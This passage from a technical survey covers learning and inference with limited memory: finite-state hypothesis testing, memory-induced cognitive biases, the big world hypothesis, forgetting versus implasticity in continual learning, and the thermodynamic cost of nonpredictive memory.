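The noisy record stays within a limit of 1 bit of mutual information, but it needs 1,024 states, as many as an exact record of ten tosses.

Encoding many such records together would close this gap, but the encoder would need all of them at once. An agent receives one observation and must choose one action at each step, so Fox rules out coding in blocks. An agent that waited for 1,000 observations would have to store them uncompressed in the meantime and act without the finished code.

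Fox mentions two ways around this. A single observation, such as a camera image, may be complex enough to count as a block. The designer can also sometimes match the memory channel to the source so that coding one symbol at a time loses nothing. For example, a memory cell that flips its contents 11 per cent of the time can carry at most half a bit. If the agent stores a fair coin toss in it directly, the error rate is the lowest any code could achieve with half a bit per toss. A limit on mutual information therefore describes unreliable hardware well, but the number of states is a better measure for a reliable digital memory.

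### Telling two coins apart

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated exactly how much a limited number of states harms an agent in one simple problem. The agent watches tosses of a coin and has to say which of two known biases it has. It has m memory states and must use the same inference policy at every step, though the policy may include random choices. If both biases are equally likely at the start, the long-run error rate cannot fall below

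1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

An outcome's likelihood ratio is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other, the ratios are 1.5 for heads and 1/1.5 for tails, so γ is 2.25 and the floor is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)).

| Memory states | Lowest long-run error rate |
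|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 30.8% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.05% |

Someone who counts every toss needs only 23 tosses to get their error rate below 16.5 per cent, and it then keeps falling towards zero. An agent with five states can't get its error rate below 16.5 per cent even after a million tosses. But this minimum falls exponentially as states are added, and twenty states take less than five bits of storage.

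Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, outline the proof. For the two coins, it goes as follows:

1. After a long time, the agent spends a stable fraction of its time in each memory state. For each state, divide this fraction under the 0.6 coin by the fraction under the 0.4 coin. The result, λ, measures the evidence that the state provides. Number the states from the lowest λ to the highest.
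2. Draw a line between states i and i+1. In the long run, the agent crosses the line equally often in each direction, whichever coin it is watching. Each crossing follows a single toss, which is at most 1.5 times as likely under one coin as under the other. Upward crossings are therefore at most 1.5λ_i times as frequent under the 0.6 coin as under the 0.4 coin, and downward crossings are at least λ_{i+1}/1.5 times as frequent. Since the two kinds of crossing balance, λ_{i+1} is at most 2.25λ_i.
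3. The highest λ is therefore at most 2.25^(m−1) times the lowest.
4. An agent that errs equally often with either coin can at best split this range evenly between them. Its odds of being right are then the square root of the range, or 1.5^(m−1) to 1. With five states, that is about 5.06 to 1.

Hellman and Cover also give the lower limit on the error rate for unequal starting probabilities. An agent that starts out 90 per cent sure of one coin gains nothing from watching the tosses if it has only three states, so it should stick with its first guess. A fourth state lowers its error rate only from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

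### A machine that rarely changes its mind

The machine that approaches the lowest possible error rate has its states in a row. It moves one state up after heads and one down after tails, and it guesses according to which end it is nearer. When it sees contrary evidence in an end state, it leaves that state with only a small probability δ. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the machine moves only on the outcome that most strongly favours each hypothesis.

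For five states and the same two coins, the long-run error rate depends on δ as follows:

| Chance of leaving an end state after a contrary toss | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.7% |
| 0 | 30.8% |

With δ = 1, the machine is an ordinary counter and spends much of its time in the middle states, where its evidence is weak. A smaller δ keeps it at the ends for longer without weakening the evidence those states provide. If δ is zero, the machine stops at whichever end it reaches first, and reaching an end once is much weaker evidence. There is therefore no best machine, because reducing δ always improves the machine as long as δ stays above zero.

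The low error rate also takes time. With δ = 0.01, a machine at the wrong end needs about 400 tosses on average to reach the right one. More memory would make it faster. A machine with 21 states that stops for good at either end has an error rate of 1.7 per cent and takes about 48 tosses on average. Hellman and Cover's design can get arbitrarily close to the same error rate with 11 states, but only over a very long run.

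All this assumes that the coin never changes. In the two-state world of our running example, which switches at one step in five, a memory that ignored contrary evidence would soon be out of date.

### What a count of states leaves out

An agent may also rely on resources outside its memory, the most powerful of which is a clock. If the update rule can depend on the time, three states are enough to make the error rate arbitrarily small.

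Berg and colleagues describe an earlier four-state machine by Cover. It divides the coin tosses into blocks and checks alternately for a block of all heads and a block of all tails. Its memory holds the current guess and one bit recording whether the run being checked for is still unbroken. The machine changes its guess only when a check succeeds.

Suppose the i-th block of each kind has about log₂ i tosses. With the 0.6 coin, the chance that a block is all heads is about i^(−0.74), and the chance that it is all tails is about i^(−1.32). The chances of all heads have an infinite sum over i, so blocks of all heads keep occurring. The chances of all tails have a finite sum, so blocks of all tails eventually stop, and from then on the guess stays right. But the machine has to track where each block begins and ends, and counting a million tosses takes about 20 bits. Berg and colleagues therefore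 require the clock to be part of the memory.

Extra memory can make up for a lack of randomness. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any given problem, a deterministic rule needs only a fixed number of extra bits to beat the best randomised rule, however large the memory. For the two coins, about one extra bit is enough, because the deterministic machine that stops at its ends needs roughly twice as many states to match the error floor. The number of extra bits depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Hellman and Cover showed that for any number of states, there are problems where every deterministic machine with that many states does little better than guessing, while a randomised one is almost always right.

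Recent work suggests that the floor does not depend on the coin's bias staying fixed. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary choose new probabilities for each observation, within a range that depends on which hypothesis is true. The adversary can see all past observations and memory states. They proved that one extra memory state is enough to achieve an error rate no higher than the floor for the hardest fixed pair of distributions. For a coin whose bias can vary between 0.6 and 0.8 under one hypothesis and between 0.2 and 0.4 under the other, the extra state is unnecessary, and the floor for five states remains 16.5 per cent.

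Much less is known about how memory trades off against the number of observations. Berg and colleagues know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked out the whole trade-off. But for some problems, such as learning parities, too little memory makes the number of observations needed grow exponentially.

### Biases that follow from a good memory rule

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, used this kind of machine as a model of human judgement. The agent receives signals about a question with two possible answers. After each signal, it has a fixed chance of having to decide, and it uses the memory rule that gives the best expected result. In an earlier version of the paper, Wilson (2003) showed that as this chance becomes very small, the best rule approaches Hellman and Cover's machine, in which the agent starts in the middle state, moves one state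 per signal and almost never leaves an end state.

In state i of N, the agent's belief is the same as if it remembered i − 1 signals for one answer and N − i for the other. An agent with five states therefore always acts as if it remembered four signals, and each move replaces one of them with its opposite. Suppose each signal is right 60 per cent of the time, and the agent starts with two signals on each side and even odds. After one signal it has three against one, and its confidence rises to 69 per cent, when it should be only 60. After twenty signals for the same answer, its confidence is only 84 per cent, when it should be above 99.9. Psychologists have reported the same pattern in people, who are overconfident after weak evidence and underconfident after strong evidence.

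The agent also shows confirmation bias, since it ignores nearly all contrary evidence once it reaches an end state. Early signals therefore influence it more than later ones in a short sequence. In a very long sequence, the agent has time to leave the end states, so the latest signals matter more.

Two such agents can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In Wilson's example, one agent starts in state 2 of 5, mildly doubting that capital punishment deters crime, and another starts in state 4, mildly believing it. Both read four studies in the same order. The first and last are evidence against deterrence, and the second and third are evidence for it. The first study moves the doubter to state 1, where it will probably ignore the rest. The believer drops to state 3, climbs to state 5 after the next two studies and will probably ignore the last. Both end up more convinced of their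 original views, as did most of the supporters and opponents of capital punishment in a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper.

Each agent occasionally leaves its end state, so neither is stuck there. But more evidence doesn't bring them into lasting agreement. If both have five states, randomise independently and see the same 60 per cent signals indefinitely, each is wrong about 16.5 per cent of the time, so they disagree about 28 per cent of the time.

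Some of these predictions depend on the decision being far off. Hu (2022), in *Forgetful updating and stubborn decision-makers*, kept the chance of having to decide fixed. If a signal almost proves one answer, the best rule is then to jump straight to the end state for that answer and never leave, unless the agent was nearly convinced of that answer to begin with. A rare misleading signal can therefore leave the agent with the wrong answer permanently. Hu also found that the agent should ignore sufficiently weak signals, as in Wilson's model, but may respond to several strong signals rather than only the strongest in each direction.

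The larger difficulty is that the explanation requires a very small memory. With 60 per cent signals and twenty states, the long-run error rate is only 0.05 per cent, and Wilson agrees that the biases become very unlikely as the number of states grows. Twenty states fit in five bits, and a person has far more memory than that. The explanation therefore works only if people devote very little memory to any one question, or if the questions are much harder than telling two coins apart. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, takes the second approach and argues that a problem's complexity relative to a person's cognitive ability could explain many anomalies in learning. Wilson's model shows that using a small memory well can produce biased judgement, but it doesn't show that human biases arise this way.

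### Convergence with finitely many states

Abel and colleagues model learning agents in general as having finitely many states. They define a bounded agent by a finite set of agent states, a starting state, a control policy and a rule that updates the state after each action and observation. The agent state covers everything about the agent, including learned weights. The update must be deterministic, so Hellman and Cover's machine fits the definition only if its random choices come from outside, as part of its observations.

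This definition covers every learning program that runs on a real computer without access to random bits. It is too broad to predict much about performance, since even a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Abel and colleagues use it to define when an agent has converged, without referring to the states of the world.

By this definition, an agent's behaviour has converged once the number of states needed to reproduce it from then on can no longer fall. For example, an agent that counts heads and tails until either count reaches 51, then gives the same answer for ever, needs 2,603 states at the start but only one after at most 101 tosses. An ordinary five-state counter always needs all five states, so it has converged before the first toss, even though its guess will keep changing.

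The definition also covers every history that could occur, however unlikely. The size of a 21-state counter that stops at either end therefore never falls below 21 under this definition. The counter will almost certainly stop soon, but heads and tails could alternate for any length of time and keep it running.

The performance-based definition of convergence uses the *distortion*, which is the largest difference in expected future performance between two visits to the same agent state. The agent has converged when this difference stops falling. Suppose an agent watching the repeating sequence 0011 remembers only the latest symbol and always guesses that it will repeat. It is right after the first 0 of a pair and wrong after the second, although its memory state is the same both times. If each correct guess earns 1 unit and rewards lose 10 per cent of their value per step, the two visits will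 always differ by 0.53 units. A memory that also recorded the symbol before would remove the difference.

The two kinds of convergence can occur at different times. When an agent sees the whole world state and eventually settles on a fixed response to each observation, the distortion falls to zero, and the agent needs no more states than there are possible observations. But many standard algorithms never settle this way. The classical proof that Q-learning converges relies on ever smaller corrections to its estimates of the value of each action in each situation. An agent with finitely many states can't keep making smaller corrections forever, and Abel and colleagues leave open whether a bounded version of Q-learning can also be guaranteed to converge.

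## Learning without end in a memory that is full

In many worlds, a bounded agent shouldn't settle on one set of estimates, even when it could. If the world always holds more useful information than the agent can store, the agent may do best to keep replacing what it has stored.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call such a world a big world. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises the hypothesis that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy even with infinite data.

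*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a one-bit memory. It uses the two-state world with direct sight, but the agent doesn't know how often the state switches. In one example, the switching probability is 0.2 with 90 per cent probability and 0.8 with 10 per cent probability. An agent with ample memory soon learns which value applies, and then guesses the next state correctly 80 per cent of the time. An agent that uses its single bit to store the latest observation, and always guesses that the state will stay the same, is right 74 per cent of the time on average. More experience never closes the gap. This agent replaces its stored observation with a new one at every step, even though the switching probability never changes.

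In principle, an agent with enough memory could finish learning. Kumar and colleagues cite the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe contains at most about 10^120 bits. If an agent retained everything it observed about the universe, its average shortfall after T steps would be at most about 10^120/T bits. This bound is too loose to be useful over any realistic period.

In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) turned the hypothesis into two conditions on a prediction problem. They measure capacity, c, as the mutual information between the memory state and the history. The first condition is that the lowest achievable error falls only as a power of capacity, 1/c^k. If k is 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity. In many classical problems the error falls exponentially instead, so a modest memory captures nearly everything.

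The second condition is that the best agent of any finite capacity never stops taking in new information. A memory too small to hold the whole history doesn't guarantee this by itself. Kumar and colleagues suggest that if all parts of the history were equally informative, swapping old information for new might gain nothing, and the agent could stop. But at least when capacity is measured as a number of states, continuing to learn can reduce errors even with repeated tosses of one unchanging coin, which seem equally informative. In Hellman and Cover's two-coin problem, a five-state machine that stops learning for good makes more errors than one that very occasionally changes its answer.

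As an example of a big world, they used Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. An infinite row can carry out any computation. They simulated 32 cells, showed a neural network 16 of them, and trained it to predict those 16 cells up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer forecasts, doubling the size of the network roughly halved the error. However, the network sees only the present, so the experiment tests the effect of network size rather than memory of the past. The simulation restarts every 100 steps from the next whole number in binary, so an agent that knew the rule and the starting number could predict everything with fewer than 100 bits of memory.

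In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues argue that limits a designer imposes on the agent are ad hoc, and point out that mutual information is hard to measure outside simple cases. In their model, the limit comes from the agent's place in the world. The world can be an infinite grid such as Conway's Game of Life, where simple local rules can carry out any computation, and the agent is a finite part of it. However large the agent is, the rest of the world is larger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent inside its world can't model that world in every detail, because the model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent.

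Lewandowski and colleagues show that an agent in their setting must keep learning, but only if its goal is *interactivity*, meaning behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. Their experiments measured interactivity by how much continued learning reduced prediction error, compared with an agent that stopped learning. An agent that stops gains nothing on this measure by definition, so the result doesn't show that an agent with a different goal, such as a thermostat, needs to keep learning.

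### Two ways to lose useful information

A memory can lack useful information because the agent dropped it (forgetting) or never took it in (*implasticity*). In their 2023 monograph, Kumar and colleagues show that the two together account for all the prediction error that a limited memory causes.

They compare the best forecast from the observable history, H_t, with the best forecast from the memory state, M_t. The average divergence between the two forecasts is I(O_{t+1}; H_t | M_t), the information about the next observation that the history contains and the memory lacks. To split it, they use the chain rule for mutual information:

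I(X; Y, Z | W) = I(X; Y | W) + I(X; Z | Y, W)

In words, what two sources reveal together is what the first reveals plus what the second adds to it. The derivation has four steps:

1. Add all earlier memory states to the history. This doesn't change the error, because they contain no information about the world that the history lacks.
2. Go through the past one update at a time, starting with the latest. The update k steps ago combined the old memory state M_{t−k−1} with the observation O_{t−k} to produce M_{t−k}. By the chain rule, its share of the error is whatever those two inputs reveal about O_{t+1} beyond what M_{t−k} and all later observations reveal.
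3. Apply the chain rule again to separate the two inputs. The part from the observation is I(O_{t+1}; O_{t−k} | M_{t−k}, later observations), which is implasticity. The part that the old memory state adds is I(O_{t+1}; M_{t−k−1} | M_{t−k}, O_{t−k}, later observations), which is forgetting.
4. Add up the shares of all past updates.

If the statistics of the observations and the memory stay constant over time, the long-run totals are simply

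forgetting = I(future; M_{t−1} | M_t, O_t)

implasticity = I(future; O_t | M_t)

In the repeating sequence 0011, an agent's error can come entirely from forgetting or entirely from implasticity. The full history determines the next symbol, but to an agent that stores only the latest symbol, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, so its error is 1 bit per step. The agent stores every new symbol, so its implasticity is zero. All of its error is forgetting, because also remembering the symbol before the latest one would reveal the position in the cycle. An agent that stores the first symbol it sees and never updates its memory also has an error of 1 bit per step, but all of it is implasticity.

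The split between forgetting and implasticity depends partly on a convention. If the old memory state and the new observation both contain a useful fact that the new memory state lacks, this order of steps counts the loss as implasticity. The opposite order would count it as forgetting, but the total would be the same.

Both terms count only information about the future that later observations don't supply. Many tests of learning programs instead check whether a program can still do everything it once learned. Kumar and colleagues describe a software engineer who forgets a programming language but quickly relearns it when a year-long project requires it. The engineer would fail such a test, but forgetting the language has little effect on the year's work.

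They showed the difference with images of handwritten digits. In each task, the pixels and labels were scrambled. Every second task reused the first scrambling, and each of the others used a new one that never came back. One program could store a million past examples for further practice, and another only a thousand. The program with the smaller store forgot a scrambling that never came back, while the other remembered it, but their average accuracy over the whole run was similar.

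### How fast to learn

The balance between forgetting and implasticity depends on how strongly each observation changes the memory. Kumar and colleagues analysed this balance for an agent that tracks one drifting number through noisy observations. At each step, the number keeps a fraction η of its value and receives a random shock. The agent stores an estimate and moves it a fraction α, called the *step size*, of the way towards each new observation.

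If the agent could store its estimate exactly, it would never forget anything, because it could recover the old estimate from the new one and the latest observation. Kumar and colleagues therefore add random noise to the stored value, as a stand-in for rounding, and set the noise so that the memory holds a fixed amount of information about the history.

With a very small step size, the agent takes in too little from each observation, and most of the error is implasticity. A larger step size reduces implasticity but increases forgetting, until both trends reverse slightly as the step size approaches 1. The best step size depends on how quickly the world changes. If the number has a variance of 1 and the observation noise a variance of 0.25, their formula gives:

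| Fraction of its value the number keeps per step | Best step size |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 |

In a slower world, old observations stay relevant for longer, so the agent should average over more of them.

In this example, the best step size doesn't depend on the capacity of the memory. With a capacity of B bits, noise makes up a fraction 4^(−B) of the stored value's variance at every step size. It therefore always weakens the correlation between the memory and the future by the same factor, so the step size that is best without noise is also best with it.

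If the hardware fixes the amount of noise instead of the capacity, the best step size rises with the noise, because larger steps spread the stored values further apart and clear out old noise sooner. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has to discover the right step size must also store its estimate of it, and that their calculation leaves this storage out.

### Dividing memory among several things

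An agent that tracks more than one quantity also has to decide how much memory to give each. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* derives a rule for this in linear worlds with Gaussian noise. Capacity is again mutual information with the history, limited by I(M_t; H_t) ≤ B, and the agent aims to minimise the squared error in its estimates of the current values.

Take a single quantity first. An agent with unlimited memory would use the Kalman filter, the standard method for computing the best estimate from all observations so far. Let E be the error that remains even then, and V the extra error of an agent with no memory at all. With B bits, the lowest possible error is

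E + V · 4^(−B)

Each bit of memory removes three quarters of the remaining avoidable error. To achieve this, the agent scales down the Kalman estimate, adds random noise, and stores the result. With one bit, it scales the estimate to 75 per cent of its value.

The agent can update this memory using only the old memory state and the new observation. Each update shrinks the noise already in the memory, and the agent adds just enough new noise to stay within its capacity. Updating this way can fail when several quantities influence one another, because updating a stored quantity may require one that the agent hasn't stored. The paper gives conditions under which step-by-step updating works, but the best memory is unknown for some systems that don't meet them.

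When the quantities are independent, each small addition of memory should go to whichever one has the most avoidable error left. All the quantities that receive memory therefore end up with the same avoidable error. A quantity whose V is below that level gets no memory.

Suppose an agent tracks two processes. At each step, the slow one keeps 99 per cent of its value and the fast one 90 per cent, and each receives a random shock with a variance of 1. The observation noise also has a variance of 1. For the slow process, E is 0.62 and V is 49.6. For the fast one, E is 0.60 and V is 4.67. The first 1.71 bits should all go to the slow process, since that is how much it takes to bring its avoidable error down to 4.67. The agent should then divide any further memory equally. With 3 bits in total, the results are:

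| Bits for the slow process | Bits for the fast process | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.65 |
| 2.35 | 0.65 | 5.02 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.00 |

Without any memory the total error would be 55.5, and with unlimited memory it would be 1.21.

The agent gives the slow process more memory mainly because that process's shocks accumulate and make it vary over a wider range. If both processes had a variance of 1 and the observation noise had a variance of 0.25, the slow process would get only 0.06 bits more than the fast one. Slowness matters much more when the agent has to forecast. If the agent had to predict both values ten steps ahead, the slow process would get 1.44 bits more, because most of what the agent knows about the fast one would be out of date by then.

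How much memory a quantity gets also depends on how well the agent can observe it. One of the paper's test cases has 300 processes with the same dynamics, some much easier to observe than others. When there is enough memory for all of them, the rule gives each of the clearest processes about 0.8 bits more than each of the faintest, because the agent knows less about the faint ones and so has less worth storing.

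The avoidable error for a single process of this kind falls exponentially with capacity, so one process is not a big world, but an endless list of ever less important ones can be. If V for the i-th process is proportional to 1/i², a larger memory lets the agent track more processes, and doubling the capacity roughly halves the avoidable error. This matches the first condition for a big world, with k = 1.

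### Dividing memory between a model and a plan

In these tracking problems, memory for one process is useful even if another gets none. But for a learner that plans ahead, a model of its world is little use without a plan, and vice versa. *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Tamborski and Abel, 2025) gave such a learner 500 units of memory. Each unit could store either one observed transition, such as "moving right from here leads there", or one node in a tree of possible future moves.

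The learner had to navigate a corridor with four goals, where the more distant goals offered larger rewards. It performed best when it divided its memory roughly equally between its model and its plan. If the plan had too few units, the learner couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach a goal, and a model with too few units left it unable to predict where its moves would lead. Some of the model was useless because the learner stored randomly chosen transitions. A learner that could recognise the useful transitions might need less memory for its model.

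In a second experiment, the learner moved around a grid and collected items. Its neural network had one part for lasting knowledge and another for the current situation. Two kinds of item swapped values every 150,000 steps, so the kind that had been worth collecting became harmful. The learner earned about 0.2 units of reward per step when the network was divided equally, and 0.3 when only 10 per cent of it was for lasting knowledge. With no lasting part, it earned slightly less than 0.3, but the difference was within the margin of error. In a much larger network with more storage for past examples, it earned about 0.3 with every division, so how the network was divided mattered only when memory was scarce.

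### Is forgetting unavoidable?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Context Channel Capacity* that a neural network trained on a series of independent tasks inevitably forgets if it carries only its current parameters, and none of the earlier data, from one task to the next.

Cheng's first theorem uses the data processing inequality to show that, after the first task, the information the parameters contain about that task's data can never increase. But it could stay the same. A network that set aside some of its parameters for the first task and never changed them would lose nothing, so the theorem doesn't show that forgetting is inevitable.

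A second, stronger argument is based on counting. If the parameters can hold C bits and each independent task needs at least R bits, the network can't retain more than C/R tasks. This argument is sound, but the limit may be high. For example, a network with 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each can hold 3.2 million bits, or at most 320 tasks of 10,000 bits. The limit also doesn't depend on the order of the tasks, so a network trained on all of them at once would face the same one.

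Cheng's experiments used only five tasks, each to tell two handwritten digits apart. Ordinary training led to 97 per cent forgetting, measured as the average drop from a network's best accuracy on an earlier task to its accuracy at the end. Cheng attributes this to the lack of a signal that changes the network's parameters depending on the task. According to Cheng's main theorem, a network without such a signal must forget as much as possible.

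The experiments contradict this. A network trained on stored examples from earlier tasks forgot only 12.5 per cent, and another method forgot 6.1 per cent, although both scored zero on Cheng's measure of the signal. The proof wrongly drops a term of −1 from an inequality, which makes the bound stronger than the argument supports. It also assumes that parameters which don't reveal the current task must be wrong for it, but one set of parameters can serve several tasks.

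The method that had no forgetting used a second network to generate the parameters for each task. Cheng notes that the system's shared parts were trained jointly on the tasks and then fixed, so it didn't have to learn the tasks one after another as the other methods did.

By the counting argument, forgetting is unavoidable once the independent things worth remembering exceed the memory's capacity, but this doesn't explain the 97 per cent. The network that practised on old examples ended with an average accuracy of 86 per cent over all five tasks, so one set of parameters could hold most of what the tasks required. Ordinary training overwrote the earlier tasks long before the network was full.

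## The energy cost of remembering what does not predict

A memory is a physical object, and changing its contents can take energy. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Sivak and colleagues, 2012) showed that some of this energy depends on what the memory holds. When a changing signal drives a system, the work lost as the signal changes is proportional to the information the system holds about the signal's present value minus the information it holds about the next value. royf used the same difference to measure how much of a memory goes out of date in one time step.

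### Where the loss comes from

The system could be a memory cell that follows an input, or a molecule that responds to a chemical. Let M_t be the system's state and W_t the signal, here the state of the world. Each combination of the two has an energy, E(M, W), and the surroundings have a constant temperature T. At each step, the signal first moves from W_t to W_{t+1} while the system stays in M_t. The resulting change in the system's energy is the work done on it. The signal then stays fixed while the system moves to M_{t+1} and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

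Some of the work raises the system's *free energy*, which one could in principle turn back into work. The rest is dissipated and cannot be recovered. This free energy is the system's average energy minus kT ln 2 times its entropy H(M | W) in bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

1. The average work is the average of E(M_t, W_{t+1}) minus the average of E(M_t, W_t).
2. The free energy rises by the same amount, minus kT ln 2 × [H(M_t | W_{t+1}) − H(M_t | W_t)].
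3. Subtracting the second quantity from the first cancels the energies. The dissipated work is kT ln 2 × [H(M_t | W_{t+1}) − H(M_t | W_t)].
4. H(M | W) equals H(M) − I(M; W), and H(M_t) is the same before and after because only the signal has changed. This leaves

dissipated work = kT ln 2 × [I(M_t; W_t) − I(M_t; W_{t+1})]

Still and colleagues call the difference in brackets "nostalgia". The result holds however far the system is from thermal equilibrium, but they assume the system starts in equilibrium and never influences the signal. The system can lose more free energy while it relaxes, so the nostalgia summed over all steps is only a lower bound on the total loss.

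### The two-state world at room temperature

At 300 kelvin, kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In the two-state world with direct sight, an exact copy of the current state holds 1 bit, of which 0.722 bits do not predict the future. The agent therefore loses at least 2.07 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step.

A simple memory cell loses more than this. Suppose the cell has two states, and the one that matches the world has the lower energy. After each step of the world, the cell settles into thermal equilibrium. A larger energy gap between its states makes errors rarer but also increases the work done on the cell when the world switches.

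| Errors in the copy | Nonpredictive bits | Loss as the world changes (10⁻²¹ J) | Total loss (10⁻²¹ J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.336 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| 1% | 0.653 | 1.87 | 3.73 |
| 0.1% | 0.712 | 2.04 | 5.71 |
| 0.0001% | 0.722 | 2.07 | 11.4 |

As the copy becomes more reliable, the loss from nonpredictive information levels off, but the total loss keeps growing. A perfect copy would require an infinite energy gap in this kind of cell.

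The bound is much closer to the total when the world changes slowly. If the world switched only once in a thousand steps, nonpredictive information would account for 99 per cent of the loss at an error rate of 1 per cent, compared with half in the table. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found the same pattern in several two-state models. When the system responded ten times as fast as its environment changed, nonpredictive information accounted for at least 91 per cent of the loss. When the system was ten times slower, the guaranteed share was only 9 per cent. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors*, calculated a share of about a quarter for a model of a chemical-sensing molecule.

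### Erasure and machines with finite memory

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the entropy the memory loses must go into its surroundings. The limit applies only to operations that cannot be undone. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) describes Landauer's observation that any such operation can form part of a reversible one. But a reversible operation keeps enough information to recover its input, and an agent with finite memory can't accumulate such records indefinitely.

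An agent that cleared a one-bit memory before copying each new world state would release at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step. If it looked at the new state first, only 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the old copy would remain, and only this part would need erasing. The predictive part of the memory therefore saves at most 0.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step.

Garner (2021), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, derived similar limits for machines that read or write a sequence piece by piece. A machine that writes a sequence may hold information in its memory about past outputs that never shows up in later ones. The machine must do at least kT ln 2 of extra work for each such bit it discards.

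In one of Garner's examples, the two-state world is a coin that turns over with a fixed probability at each step. Two machines can produce this sequence with only one bit of memory each. The first stores its last output and discards 0.722 bits per symbol. The second generates each output one step ahead and discards nothing, because by the time it replaces the symbol in its memory, it has already written that symbol on the tape and can use this copy to clear the memory reversibly.

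An agent that only watches the world can't do this, because it would have to know the next state. For a machine that reads one symbol at a time without changing it, Garner recovers the formula of Still and colleagues. The size of the memory doesn't determine the loss. For the repeating sequence 0011, a machine that tracks its position in the cycle stores 2 bits, but the minimum loss is zero because all of its memory is predictive.

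### Extracting work with a memory

A memory that stores nothing also has zero nostalgia, so these bounds give an agent a reason to drop useless information but no reason to remember anything. In *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (2017), Susanne Still looked for a reason to remember in engines that use information to extract work.

The best-known example is Leo Szilard's engine, a box that contains a single gas particle. An observer puts a partition in the middle, records which side the particle is on, and lets the particle push the partition towards the empty side. This yields at most kT ln 2 of work, and making the record takes at least that much.

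Now suppose the observer records which third of the box the particle is in. The record contains 1.585 bits, but only 0.667 bits are useful, because finding the particle in the middle third gives no information about which side is empty. The engine therefore loses at least 2.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per cycle. An observer who records nothing avoids this loss but extracts no work.

Memory can produce a net gain if the engine makes its record at a temperature T and extracts work at a higher temperature T′. The most work it can produce is then proportional to

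I(M; relevant variable) − (T/T′) I(M; data)

This is the information bottleneck, with the ratio of temperatures as the weight λ on storage. In the two-state world, the best memory stores nothing unless λ is below 0.36. An engine that records the current state at 300 kelvin and extracts work from the next one would therefore need T′ above 833 kelvin for remembering to be worthwhile. *The physical observer in a Szilard engine with uncertainty* (2023) describes a physical memory that reaches the corresponding limit on dissipation.

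The engine's design determines which information is relevant, such as which side of the partition the particle is on. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) argues more generally that thermodynamics alone doesn't explain why one learned distinction matters and another doesn't.

An engine can also use its memory to extract work from a sequence of symbols. If two symbols are equally common overall, an ideal engine gains 1 + log₂ p units of work from a symbol it forecast with probability p, where each unit is kT ln 2. With the correct forecasts for the two-state world, the engine gains 0.678 units when the state stays the same and loses 1.322 when it switches. Its average gain is 0.278 units per step, which matches the predictive information. An engine built for a 99 per cent chance of staying would lose an average of 0.34 units per step in the same world.

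Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, studied engines fitted to a limited record. More memory states let an engine exploit more patterns in the record, but some were coincidences, and the engine then dissipated extra energy on new data. With unlimited memory, the engine that extracts the most work from the record simply stores it. On any other sequence, it would assign zero probability to a symbol that occurs, and the loss would be unlimited. Boyd and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising complexity during training.

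### Agents that act

An agent that acts can change the signal it is trying to predict. Still and colleagues exclude this case. royf's simple formula for memory going out of date failed in the same situation, when the poker player stacked the deck. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) calculated how much energy such an agent can extract from its environment.

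In their model, each observation arrives on a physical carrier, such as a particle that can be in one of two positions. The agent sends its action back on the same carrier. It gains work by turning a symbol it can predict into one that its memory doesn't predict. In units of kT ln 2, the most it can gain per round is the long-run average of

H(A_t | M_t) − H(O_t | M_t)

where O_t is the observation that follows action A_t. The agent should therefore be able to predict its observations from its memory, but not its actions.

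If actions don't affect later observations, these two aims don't conflict. Fiderer and colleagues proved that for any number of memory states, the agents that extract the most work predict as well as their memory allows. They also choose their actions completely at random and keep no record of them.

When an agent's actions affect what it observes, the agent that predicts best may extract less work than others. In one of their examples, action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent has to remember its action to predict as well as possible, but then H(A_t | M_t) is zero and it can't extract work. An agent that forgets its actions and chooses them evenly gains 0.189 units of work per round. The agent that gains the most, 0.272 units, also forgets its actions but chooses 0 about 71 per cent of the time, which makes its observations more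 predictable.

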